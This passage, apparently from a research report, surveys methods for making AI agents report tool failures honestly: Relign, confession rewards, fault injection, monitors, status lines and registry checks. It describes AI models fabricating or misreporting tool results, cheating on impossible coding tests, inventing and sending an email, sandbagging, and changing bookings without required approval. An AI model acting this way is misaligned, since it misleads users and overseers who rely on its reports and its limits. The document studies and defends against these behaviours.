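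The grader can require a failed call in the log before it rewards an agent for admitting failure. An agent that writes "The order database is down" without making a call has fabricated a failure, even if the database really is down. Incomplete requests are an exception, because an agent with no order number is right to ask for one before calling anything.

The matched set should also include temporary failures. If every error in training is permanent, an agent may learn to stop at the first error, even though a second attempt would often succeed. A third version of the task, in which the first lookup fails and the second returns the record, would reward the agent for trying again.

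OpenAI's account of the GPT-5 training does not mention matching each broken task with a working version. The model presumably also trained on many ordinary tasks in which giving up earned no reward, but those would not be matched to the broken ones. The idea is easier to find in published work on preference training. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin et al., 2025), for instance, builds DPO pairs in which the rejected responses include needless refusals as well as invented tools.

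### Relign

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company AISpeech trained agents on a similar mixture of working and broken tasks, using a method called Relign. Their paper, *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), divides hallucinated tool calls into four types.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The tool does not exist or has nothing to do with the task | A call to a translation tool to find a parcel |
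| Timing | The agent repeats a call with the same input and gets the same output | Two identical lookups of order 5512 |
| Format | The call has the wrong structure, or an argument is missing or misnamed | `get_order_status` with no order number |
| Content | The agent invents the value of an argument | A lookup of an order number the customer never gave |

A program detects most format errors, and GPT-4o judges whether the tool fits the task and whether the arguments come from the user's request. Human reviewers found these judgements 92.7% accurate. Timing errors are defined so strictly that retrying a failed lookup counts as a hallucination if the agent receives the same error.

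An agent that can only call tools or finish has few good options when a call cannot work. Relign adds two actions: "ChangeTools", which the agent uses to report that the available tools do not fit the task, and "TalkToUser", which it uses to ask the user for missing information. Xu and colleagues call these indecisive actions and train the agent to rank them above a hallucinated call but below a correct one. A ternary reward uses the same order, but applies it to the final answer instead of each step.

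The researchers started with 10,000 tasks from ToolBench, a public collection built around real programming interfaces. They left 4,000 unchanged, swapped the tools for unsuitable ones in 3,000, and removed necessary information from the other 3,000. They fine-tuned the model on examples of the right action in each case. Then they sampled ten trajectories in each round from the fine-tuned model on these tasks and had GPT-4o sort the actions into correct, indecisive and hallucinated. From these they made between 14,000 and 19,000 preference pairs per model for DPO.

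The unchanged tasks protect against the giving-up problem because many of their preference pairs will have a correct call as the chosen response and an indecisive action as the rejected one. Each task appears in training either intact or altered, but not both, so the two sets are not strictly matched.

#### The Reliable Pass Rate

An agent can appear to complete a task although its answer rests on an invented argument. Xu and colleagues correct for this with the following measure:

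Reliable Pass Rate = pass rate − share of all tasks that passed with a hallucinated result

A language model decides whether a hallucinated call affected the final result. If an agent passes 83 of 100 tasks, but 17 of those passes depend on hallucinated calls, its Reliable Pass Rate is 66%. Hallucinated calls in failed tasks do not lower the rate further.

The test set has 348 ordinary tasks, 262 with missing information and 348 with unsuitable tools. The starting models in this table had already received ordinary training on ToolBench.

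| Model | Hallucinated calls | Pass rate | Reliable Pass Rate | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% | 82.6% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| With Relign | 14.6% | 87.7% | 77.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 83.7% | 65.1% | 2.4 |
| With Relign | 17.6% | 86.9% | 73.0% | 1.7 |
| ToolLLaMA-7B | 56.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 3.7 |
| With Relign | 18.3% | 76.9% | 69.1% | 0.9 |

For comparison, GPT-4o made hallucinated calls at a rate of 8.3% and had a Reliable Pass Rate of 74.8%.

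The overall scores cannot rule out that an agent gives up too often. Nearly two-thirds of the test tasks are impossible as posed, and the high pass rates imply that an agent can pass many of them without completing the original request. If every justified refusal counts as a pass, an agent that always gave up would score about 64%, close to the untrained Llama's Reliable Pass Rate. The unaltered tasks are therefore a better test. Xu and colleagues report that Relign improved every measure on those tasks too, so needless refusals do not seem to explain its lower hallucination rate.

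Both stages of training contributed. For Llama, fine-tuning alone reduced hallucinated calls to 23.4%, and DPO alone to 46.1%. One likely reason DPO did less on its own is that it needs examples of each action to compare, and a model that has never learned to ask the user or change tools will seldom produce them. StepTool, an earlier method that rewards each step of tool use, left the rate at 52.9%.

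Increasing the number of standard ToolBench training examples from 1,000 to 5,000 did not reduce hallucination either. The Reliable Pass Rate rose, but hallucination stayed level or increased slightly. The researchers suggest that the model learned to make correct calls but saw too few examples of tasks that could not be completed. Larger models did hallucinate less with the same data.

The gains were smaller on APIBench, a separate test of choosing and calling machine-learning tools. For example, on the TensorHub tasks where a search program supplied the candidate tools, hallucination fell from 10.5% to 5.5% and call accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.5%. The main test has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the researchers altered its tasks in the same ways as the training tasks and GPT-4o helped to grade both. The results also concern calls with bad tools or arguments, and do not show whether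 the agent honestly reports an error after a valid call fails.

Xu and colleagues offer a second measure, "utility", which would make a poor training reward because it can rank a hallucinated result above an honest failure, the opposite of what the researchers want. It gives 20 points for completing a task, subtracts 10 for hallucination, and subtracts up to 10 for unnecessary calls. As printed, the formula gives 10 points to a task completed with a hallucinated call and no extra calls, and 0 to an honest failure.

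### When the tool works but returns a wrong answer

A wrong answer from a tool that runs normally is harder to notice than a disabled tool or an error code. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a simulated environment in which a tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic found the pattern with its automated behavioural audit, in which one model invents scenarios to test another. Misrepresented tool results were also among the most common concerning behaviours in a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. In some transcripts, the model claimed to have used tools that had failed or that it had never called. The model was still changing during training, so these transcripts are not direct evidence of how the released version behaves.

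Internal features associated with bugs and deception were active in the example, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive. It used an attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model influence the next token. The graph showed that the tool's result favoured 492, but the model had computed 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. This earlier answer had the stronger influence. Anthropic concluded that the model had drawn on its earlier computation and had not set out to mislead.

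The features linked to deception became active after the model had written 491. Anthropic then used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. For the token after "491", one description read "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies that questioned whether the output was really 491. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model recognised the discrepancy only after misreporting the result.

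These methods are better suited to explaining one example than to estimating how often the behaviour happens. An activation oracle's descriptions may also be wrong. Anthropic gives this diagnosis but reports no change to stop the behaviour, although the same system card describes steps against other problems, such as changing the company's coding product to curb excessive initiative.

Several of the rewards that developers use handle this case badly. A grader that compares the final answer with 491 gives the misreport full credit. One that requires the answer to match the tool's output rewards 492, which is wrong. The best response gives both numbers and says that they disagree. At the order desk, a record might read "delivered, 2 October 2062", and an agent that quietly changed the year to 2026 would hide a fault in the database. A developer could train agents to report such faults in the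 same way as for broken tools, by deliberately corrupting a returned value and rewarding only answers that report the value and question it.

An agent may also respond to an impossible task by changing the task. Anthropic gave its models coding problems with no valid solution, so a model had to either report this or cheat, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem.

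| Model | Cheated, minimal instructions | Cheated, told to report infeasible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 23% |

The instruction reduced cheating in all four models, but the rate remained substantial. In tests where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, it used such workarounds even when instructed not to. When asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox, it sometimes made one up and sent it. A reward for admitting failure therefore has to depend on the agent's actions as well as its final message, because a later apology does not undo sending an invented email.

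### Confessions with a separate reward

All of these training tasks require someone to break something, so they only cover failures the designer thought of. OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty after ordinary tasks. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that asks the model for a confession after it completes a task. The confession states what a good answer should have achieved, whether the model's answer achieved it, and any uncertainties or conflicts along the way.

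A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not change the reward for the task. Suppose the order agent guesses "in transit", happens to be right and earns 1 point for the task. If it lost that point by admitting the guess, training would favour concealment. With separate rewards, the agent keeps the point and can earn another for admitting that it guessed.

The confession judge can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on the task. In its confession, the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, which is easy to write and verify. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward as long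 as the judge accepts the confession more than half the time.

One experiment tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. Each task required a certain number of words per sentence, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", even when the count was wrong. As training continued, the judge became worse at noticing violations in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. The judge could still verify a violation once the confession pointed it out, even though it could not count reliably.

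Barak and colleagues also compared the model's confessions before and after training, using several kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not targeted. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because it rarely confessed to a fault even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The main exception was a test for deliberately poor performance, in which the model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a consequence described in the prompt.

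Confessions avoid the giving-up problem, because the model earns nothing extra by abandoning the task. The judge also needs no reference answers, so a developer can add confessions to any training environment. But a confession comes after the answer. If the order agent tells the customer "in transit" and then confesses to guessing, the customer already has the wrong answer, and the refund agent will see the confession only if the harness passes it on. Training on confessions also doesn't remove the reward for a lucky guess.

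The rigid format is another limitation. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may honestly answer the questions it receives but leave out problems nobody asked about. In their early comparison, a monitor often did worse with the confession than with the model's written reasoning, although the confession sometimes helped. Many of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not the kind of fault confessions are meant to report.

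Models were also less likely to confess when they had failed through confusion than when they had knowingly broken a rule. Opus 4.6 might therefore confess to its misreported 491, since it seemed to register the discrepancy afterwards. A confession would be much harder to get from the factory agent that searched for "BOND-1", because it treated an empty result as proof of excellent quality and its answer shows no sign that it had detected a mistake.

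## How far the gains carry over to whole pipelines

Most of the experiments so far measured one answer or one short task at a time. A pipeline may chain dozens of steps, so even a low rate of fabrication per step can spoil a large share of runs.

### From one step to twenty

Suppose each step has the same chance f of adding a fabrication that nobody detects, and that the steps are independent. The chance that a run of n steps contains at least one is

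1 − (1 − f)^n

| Chance per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

If training cuts the fabrication rate per step from 1% to 0.5%, the share of 20-step runs with at least one fabrication falls from about 18% to about 10%. The share also drops by nearly half, but it starts much higher. Keeping it below 1% would require a rate of about one fabrication per 2,000 steps.

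Steps in a real run are not independent, because they share a task, often a model, and sometimes a faulty tool. Suppose the order database works in 90% of runs, and the agents never fabricate in those. In the other 10%, each step has a 10% chance of a fabrication. The average is still 1% per step, but only about 9% of runs contain a fabrication. Those runs average 2.3 fabrications each, compared with 1.1 if steps were independent.

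Later steps can also catch an error or build on it. If they catch half the fabrications, that has the same effect as halving the fabrication rate per step. But if the refund agent trusts a false report that order 5512 is back, it pays the customer £60, and a third agent may then list the missing parcel as stock. Both agents would describe their own work truthfully, so their call logs would look normal. When Gurram changed one argument in agents' tool calls, the agents rarely noticed, so it is unsafe to assume that later steps will catch most errors.

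### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts at the same task show how strongly failures cluster. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Their benchmark, ThinkingBox, gives the agent a fresh copy of a company's systems and a simulated user who reveals some details only if asked. The tasks include changing hotel bookings, updating insurance claims and giving employees access to software.

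| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Opus 5 had the same independent 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A business could find many of those tasks by testing and leave them to people. Kimi-K3's average is only 9 percentage points lower, but it repeats its successes much less reliably, so a single successful test of Kimi-K3 is weaker evidence than one of Opus 5 that the model will do the same task correctly next time.

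Princeton University's *Key Findings*, from its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), reports that over 24 months of model development, average accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability here includes consistency between attempts, tolerance of faults and reworded instructions, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. The reliability gains were moderate in highly structured settings and barely visible in open-ended tasks.

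In HAL's results, recent models are better calibrated but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they will fail, and on some benchmarks they have become worse at it. This matters for rewards for stated confidence, because even a well-calibrated agent may not separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose the order agent is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but a harness that blocks refunds below 95% confidence would block every refund, and one with a 60% threshold would allow them all. The agent's confidence has to vary with its chance of being right for a threshold to separate good answers from bad ones.

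HAL also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Princeton researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their attempts vary more. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violations, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. HAL compares released models that differ in many ways, so its results can't show whether a particular training reward caused any of these trends.

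### Training on the final state of a task

Microsoft, which developed ThinkingBox with university researchers, has also used the benchmark's checks as a training reward. Each check on the final records gives 1 or 0, and the reward is their product:

reward = check₁ × check₂ × … × checkₘ

One wrong record therefore reduces the whole reward to 0. In an example from Microsoft, the checks require a support ticket with the status "solved" and certain text in a booking's special requests. Any sequence of tool calls that produces those records passes, unless the task requires or forbids a particular action.

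*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a hotel guest who asks to move from a suite to a cheaper room. The company's policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval, refunded the difference and told the guest it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model left the booking and payments untouched in all 20 attempts.

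PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, adds two measures of results across the whole benchmark, one of which improved more than the other.

| Qwen3.8-27B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

Training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. The number of tasks it could solve at all fell slightly, which fits the earlier observation that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour a model already shows. The developers chose the 187 training tasks because the starting model passed them only some of the time, so most groups of attempts would contain both passes and failures.

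The count of perfect records rose much faster than the average because eliminating a task's last few failures greatly raises its chance of a perfect record. A model that passes a task 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing it 20 times in a row. At 99%, that chance is 82%. This improvement is very useful for a pipeline that repeats the same task every day, even though the average rose by only 9 percentage points.

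The 38 tasks put the starting point at 7.5% of the benchmark, whereas Li and colleagues give 10.9% for the same model. Average success is the same in both sources, so the difference probably comes from how the measure was calculated.

According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's announcement described the benchmark as outside the domains used in training, but the notes that came with the code described new tasks from the same domains. If the notes are right, the result is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar work. Microsoft has not published the 187 training tasks, and on 25 October PyTorchKR could not open a repository needed for installation.

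The experiment also provides little evidence about honest reporting. In an earlier example, an agent told a guest that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking was empty. The false claim would score 0, but so would "I couldn't add your request". Only 30 of the 507 tasks are also graded on the final message. In the others, an agent that gets the records right can receive full marks while telling the customer something false.

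### Released models in ordinary use

Anthropic and OpenAI still track false claims of completed work in their newer models, but tests designed to provoke a failure cannot measure how often customers will encounter it.

OpenAI's deployment simulation is meant to estimate that rate before a release. Williams and colleagues choose replies at random from old conversations and have the new model rewrite them. An automated audit checks the new versions for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and grading models count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations and compare the rates.

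The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception about tool use and disallowed content. Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because the rates vary widely, which makes it easy to tell common faults from very rare ones.

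It is harder to predict whether a fault will become more or less common. In the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 7 times. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's average score was no better than that of a forecast that every rate would stay the same, although the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Rates in nine categories had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, and in those the no-change forecast was usually closer.

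Simulations have a clear advantage over ordinary tests because they are harder to recognise as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified between 99% and 100% of traditional test trajectories as tests, but only about 5% of real or simulated conversations. A simulation is therefore less likely to give a misleading result for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

#### Why tools are hard to simulate

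If testers replay a months-old conversation about order 5512, the order's record will have changed. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live database could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Testers therefore have to reconstruct the tool's response.

Tool conditions had a large effect on the forecasts. When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error for GPT-5.4, differences between the test and live systems explained most of the largest errors. The largest error, for calculator hacking, was a factor of 21, but with a perfect copy of the live system the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5.

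The researchers then tried simulating the tools with a language model, using about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model had to pick out the real trajectory from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, which is close to chance.

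A simulated tool result can be realistic and still differ from what the live tool would have returned. If a simulator returns a complete customer record where the real database would have returned a truncated one, the test will miss any fabrication that the missing data would have caused. The main forecasts also cover only one reply, so they cannot be used to measure how an error spreads through a pipeline. OpenAI reports that preliminary tests with several turns did not improve its estimates, but those estimates were for ordinary chat.

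### When a tool returns half the data

Fault injection instead breaks tools deliberately. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks that used files, databases, a local web server and a command line. The test harness interfered with a chosen tool call in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a result with missing rows. Each task had another route to the answer, so the best agents could still succeed.

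The table gives the outcomes of 2,100 runs with faults.

| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 17.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. Evidently, an agent can be good at finding another route and still report dishonestly when it fails to find one.

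Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value as fabricated, which is broader than the definition used here. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent treated them as the whole table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. That total counts as fabricated under their definition, even though the agent added the rows correctly and did not invent a tool result.

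Results with missing rows or altered figures most often led to a wrong or unsupported answer, in 38.3% of runs. After a denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended that way and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. A further experiment changed only what the faulty call returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a plain message that the data was unavailable.

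The agents seldom checked suspicious data. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated less often than those that barely retried, so repeated failure does not seem to be the main cause of fabrication.

Removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers unchanged. This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that step-by-step thinking increased tool hallucination, but their models had no suitable tool. Here, reasoning gave an agent the chance to notice that a result looked incomplete.

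#### What a monitor can check

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger language model that reviews each run once an error has appeared and can advise the agent. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor's code checks whether the answer's main values appear in the tool results and recalculates simple totals. The language model then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If any check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

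An earlier version simply asked the language model whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 hit wrong answers and 39 hit correct ones, so its verdicts were not much better than chance. The combination of code and a model worked better:

| Version | Correct | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% |
| Monitor with code checks only at the end | 54.7% | 13.4% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% |

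If each of a pipeline's 20 steps had a 2% chance of a tool fault, and each fault led to fabrication at the study's average rate, about 6.7% of runs would contain a fabrication without the monitor and 4.2% with it. The benefit depends on how often tools fail, and these figures are rough because the study's rates are for whole tasks rather than single steps.

The monitor reduced fabrication much less when results had missing or altered data, from 38.3% to only 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because the tool had reported no error. The code checks cannot help much either, because a total of $32,000 matches the rows that the agent received.

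Supervision also has drawbacks. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run to watch the agent's 11 steps. Because it used a stronger model than any of the agents, some of the improvement in correct answers may come from better advice rather than from checking. For Claude Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points but correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, so a run-time safeguard can cause over-refusal, as a training penalty can.

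### A status line before the answer

A much easier safeguard to add is an instruction that tells the agent how to report failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with questions about fictional company records. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning, or refused with a false reason such as a nonexistent privacy policy.

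When instructed to base its answer on the tool's result, the model responded dishonestly 14.1% of the time. This rate depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| Success, with an out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success, without the needed field | 14.0% |
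| Success, with no data | 8.1% |
| Success, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error or timeout | 0% |

The proposed remedy is a three-sentence instruction that requires the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The instruction lists cases that count as failures, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Out of 688 questions, 92 responses improved and one got worse.

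Two other instructions told the model to verify the tool's result but did not require a status line. They left 4.5% and 6.5% of responses dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a recognised way to report failure. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited provided one in its standard prompt. (A framework is ready-made software for building agents.)

Adding the instruction to three of those prompts helped less than adding it to the researchers' own.

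| Framework prompt | Dishonest before | Dishonest after |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 28.3% | 6.1% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| smolagents | 12.1% | 5.8% |

These roughly two- to fivefold reductions are probably a better guide for an existing pipeline than the sixteenfold drop in the main test.

A program can also read the status line. When the model wrote `FAILED`, the rest of its response was honest in at least 99.7% of cases. When it left the line out, it fabricated in nearly half of cases. At the order desk, the harness could hold any refund unless the line reads `OK`. This would help only if the model rarely wrote `OK` above an invented status.

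The experiment cannot show whether the instruction makes agents give up on good data. Every tool result was unusable, so a model that always wrote `FAILED` would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to test the instruction with working tools before using it. The judge also came from the same family as the tested model, and the researchers validated it on only 30 responses.

The figures for results with cut-off data differ widely between the two fault studies, at 3.5% here and 38.3% for the partial-data faults of Kaynar and colleagues. This is probably because the value was visibly missing here, while the agent in Kaynar's study received a plausible set of rows. An ordinary instruction to be honest cut fabrication in Kaynar's study from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but it didn't help with partial data. A status line would probably fail there too, because an agent that hasn't noticed the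 missing rows would write `OK`.

Kaynar's agents also fabricated after some clear error messages, whereas the Gemini model never did in the main condition. Their tasks had several steps and alternative routes, so an agent could go wrong while trying to recover. The 0% fabrication rate after visible errors may therefore not hold in a longer pipeline.

### When the tools change

A registry check can reject a bad call before any tool runs. In tests designed to provoke errors, Iyer collected 322 hallucinated calls from ten models, and the check rejected all of them, which its design guarantees. Larger models still needed the check. When models wrote calls as free text, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 45% of the prompts and its 675-billion-parameter model on 55%.

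Tool names can also clash when a pipeline combines tools from several providers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets one agent use many independent servers. If the shop and a courier both offer a tool called `get_order_status` and the agent gives only that name, the harness can't determine which server to call.

Iyer tested the same ten models with a combined list of this kind and found 154 errors. In 114 of them, more than one server offered the named tool. Claude Opus 4.8 made such errors on 57% of the prompts, although it made no hallucinated calls in the single-registry test with an enforced format. It often declined to make a call in that earlier test, so the difference between the two figures doesn't simply show how much harder the combined list is.

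The strictest check rejects any call whose tool name belongs to several servers. This is safe, but it also rejects every legitimate call that leaves out the server's name. A milder rule picks a server when all the candidates are equally trusted and otherwise rejects the call. It avoids needless rejections in Iyer's tests, but it could send a question about the shop's order to the courier if the shop trusts both servers equally.

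#### Fixes that depend on familiar names

Changing the tools can also undo improvements from training. Qi and colleagues tested three training methods, including Relign, and two methods that adjust a model's internal activity. They applied each method with the original tool definitions, then changed the definitions while keeping a correct tool available.

These are the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Where the argument names changed, the rates also count errors in the arguments.

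| Change to the tools | Without Relign | With Relign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 14.6% |
| Equivalent tool with another name | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| New description | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| New argument names | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| All of these together | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Extra tools with similar names | 38.0% | 41.3% |
| Average | 41.4% | 42.4% |

On both models tested, all five methods reduced errors with the original tools but raised the average error rate across the six versions. Similarly, in pairs of questions that needed different tools, when a method corrected an error on one question, it introduced an error on the other 37% to 50% of the time.

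Qi and colleagues looked for a cause by removing the list of tools and asking the models for calls anyway. The models tended to produce the same tool name each time, as if from memory, and all five methods slightly strengthened this tendency. An agent that has learned to call `get_order_status` may keep doing so after the shop renames the tool `fetch_order`.

The average gives each version equal weight, which exaggerates the problem for a pipeline whose tools rarely change. Based on the figures above, Relign would still reduce errors overall if more than about a quarter of the calls used the original definitions. The researchers also tested the five methods on only two small models, and none of the methods used the GRPO rewards described earlier. They did not test whether varying the tools' names during training, an obvious remedy, would prevent the problem.

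The researchers' remedy, EscapeGuard, needs no further training. It detects when the model's habit conflicts with the current tools and increases the model's attention to their definitions. Llama's average error rate fell from 41.4% to 17.2%, while computing time per response rose by 4% to 6%. But EscapeGuard requires access to the model's internal activity, so a business that uses a model through a provider's interface could not add it.

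### How these safeguards compare with training

Training changes what the agent tends to do, while a check in the harness can stop an error from reaching the next agent. Training and checks also miss different errors.

| Method | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for abstaining or admitting failure | Guesses and false claims similar to those in training | Unfamiliar tools and failures the agent does not notice | Training runs and possible over-refusal |
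| Reward for the final state | Wrong, missing or extra changes to records | False messages when the records are right | A simulated system and checks for every task |
| Monitor | Values that no tool returned and totals that do not match the data | Most answers based on incomplete data | About six extra model calls per run |
| Status line | Unusable results that the agent recognises | Plausible but wrong results | One extra line, with unknown effects on good results |
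| Registry check | Nonexistent tools and invalid arguments | Valid calls for the wrong order, skipped calls and invented results | An accurate list of tools |

Some combinations of training and checks are clearly useful. If a model trained on old tool names calls a tool that no longer exists, the registry check can reject the call and return an error. Agents handle visible failures like this much better than silent ones. Training that rewards honest reports of failure would add to this benefit, because it uses the kind of error message that the check produces.

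The gains from several layers of protection do not simply multiply, because training removes the easiest errors first and later layers may catch fewer of those that remain. Suppose training lowers the chance of a fabrication from 1% to 0.5% per step, and a monitor catches 60% of the fabrications the model made before training. If the monitor caught every kind equally well, the rate would fall to 0.2% per step, and about 4% of 20-step runs would contain an uncaught fabrication. But if most of the remaining errors came from incomplete data, the monitor might catch few of them, and the share of such runs would stay close to 10%.

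Using a check as a reward can also make it less informative. Sethi and colleagues suggest training models to write an accurate status line. If training rewarded every `FAILED`, an agent could learn to write it whenever a lookup was difficult. Matched tasks with working tools would discourage that, as they do for other admissions of failure. The developer would still need a separate test, never used as a reward, to tell whether the status lines had become more accurate or the agent had only learned which ones are rewarded.

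The most direct fix for incomplete data is to have the tool report it. If the database returns "50 of 100 rows", an agent or a simple program can detect that half are missing. Sethi and colleagues propose making silent failures explicit like this, but they have not tested it. A developer could also do this during training, sometimes removing rows and rewarding the agent only if it fetches the rest or says that its total is incomplete.
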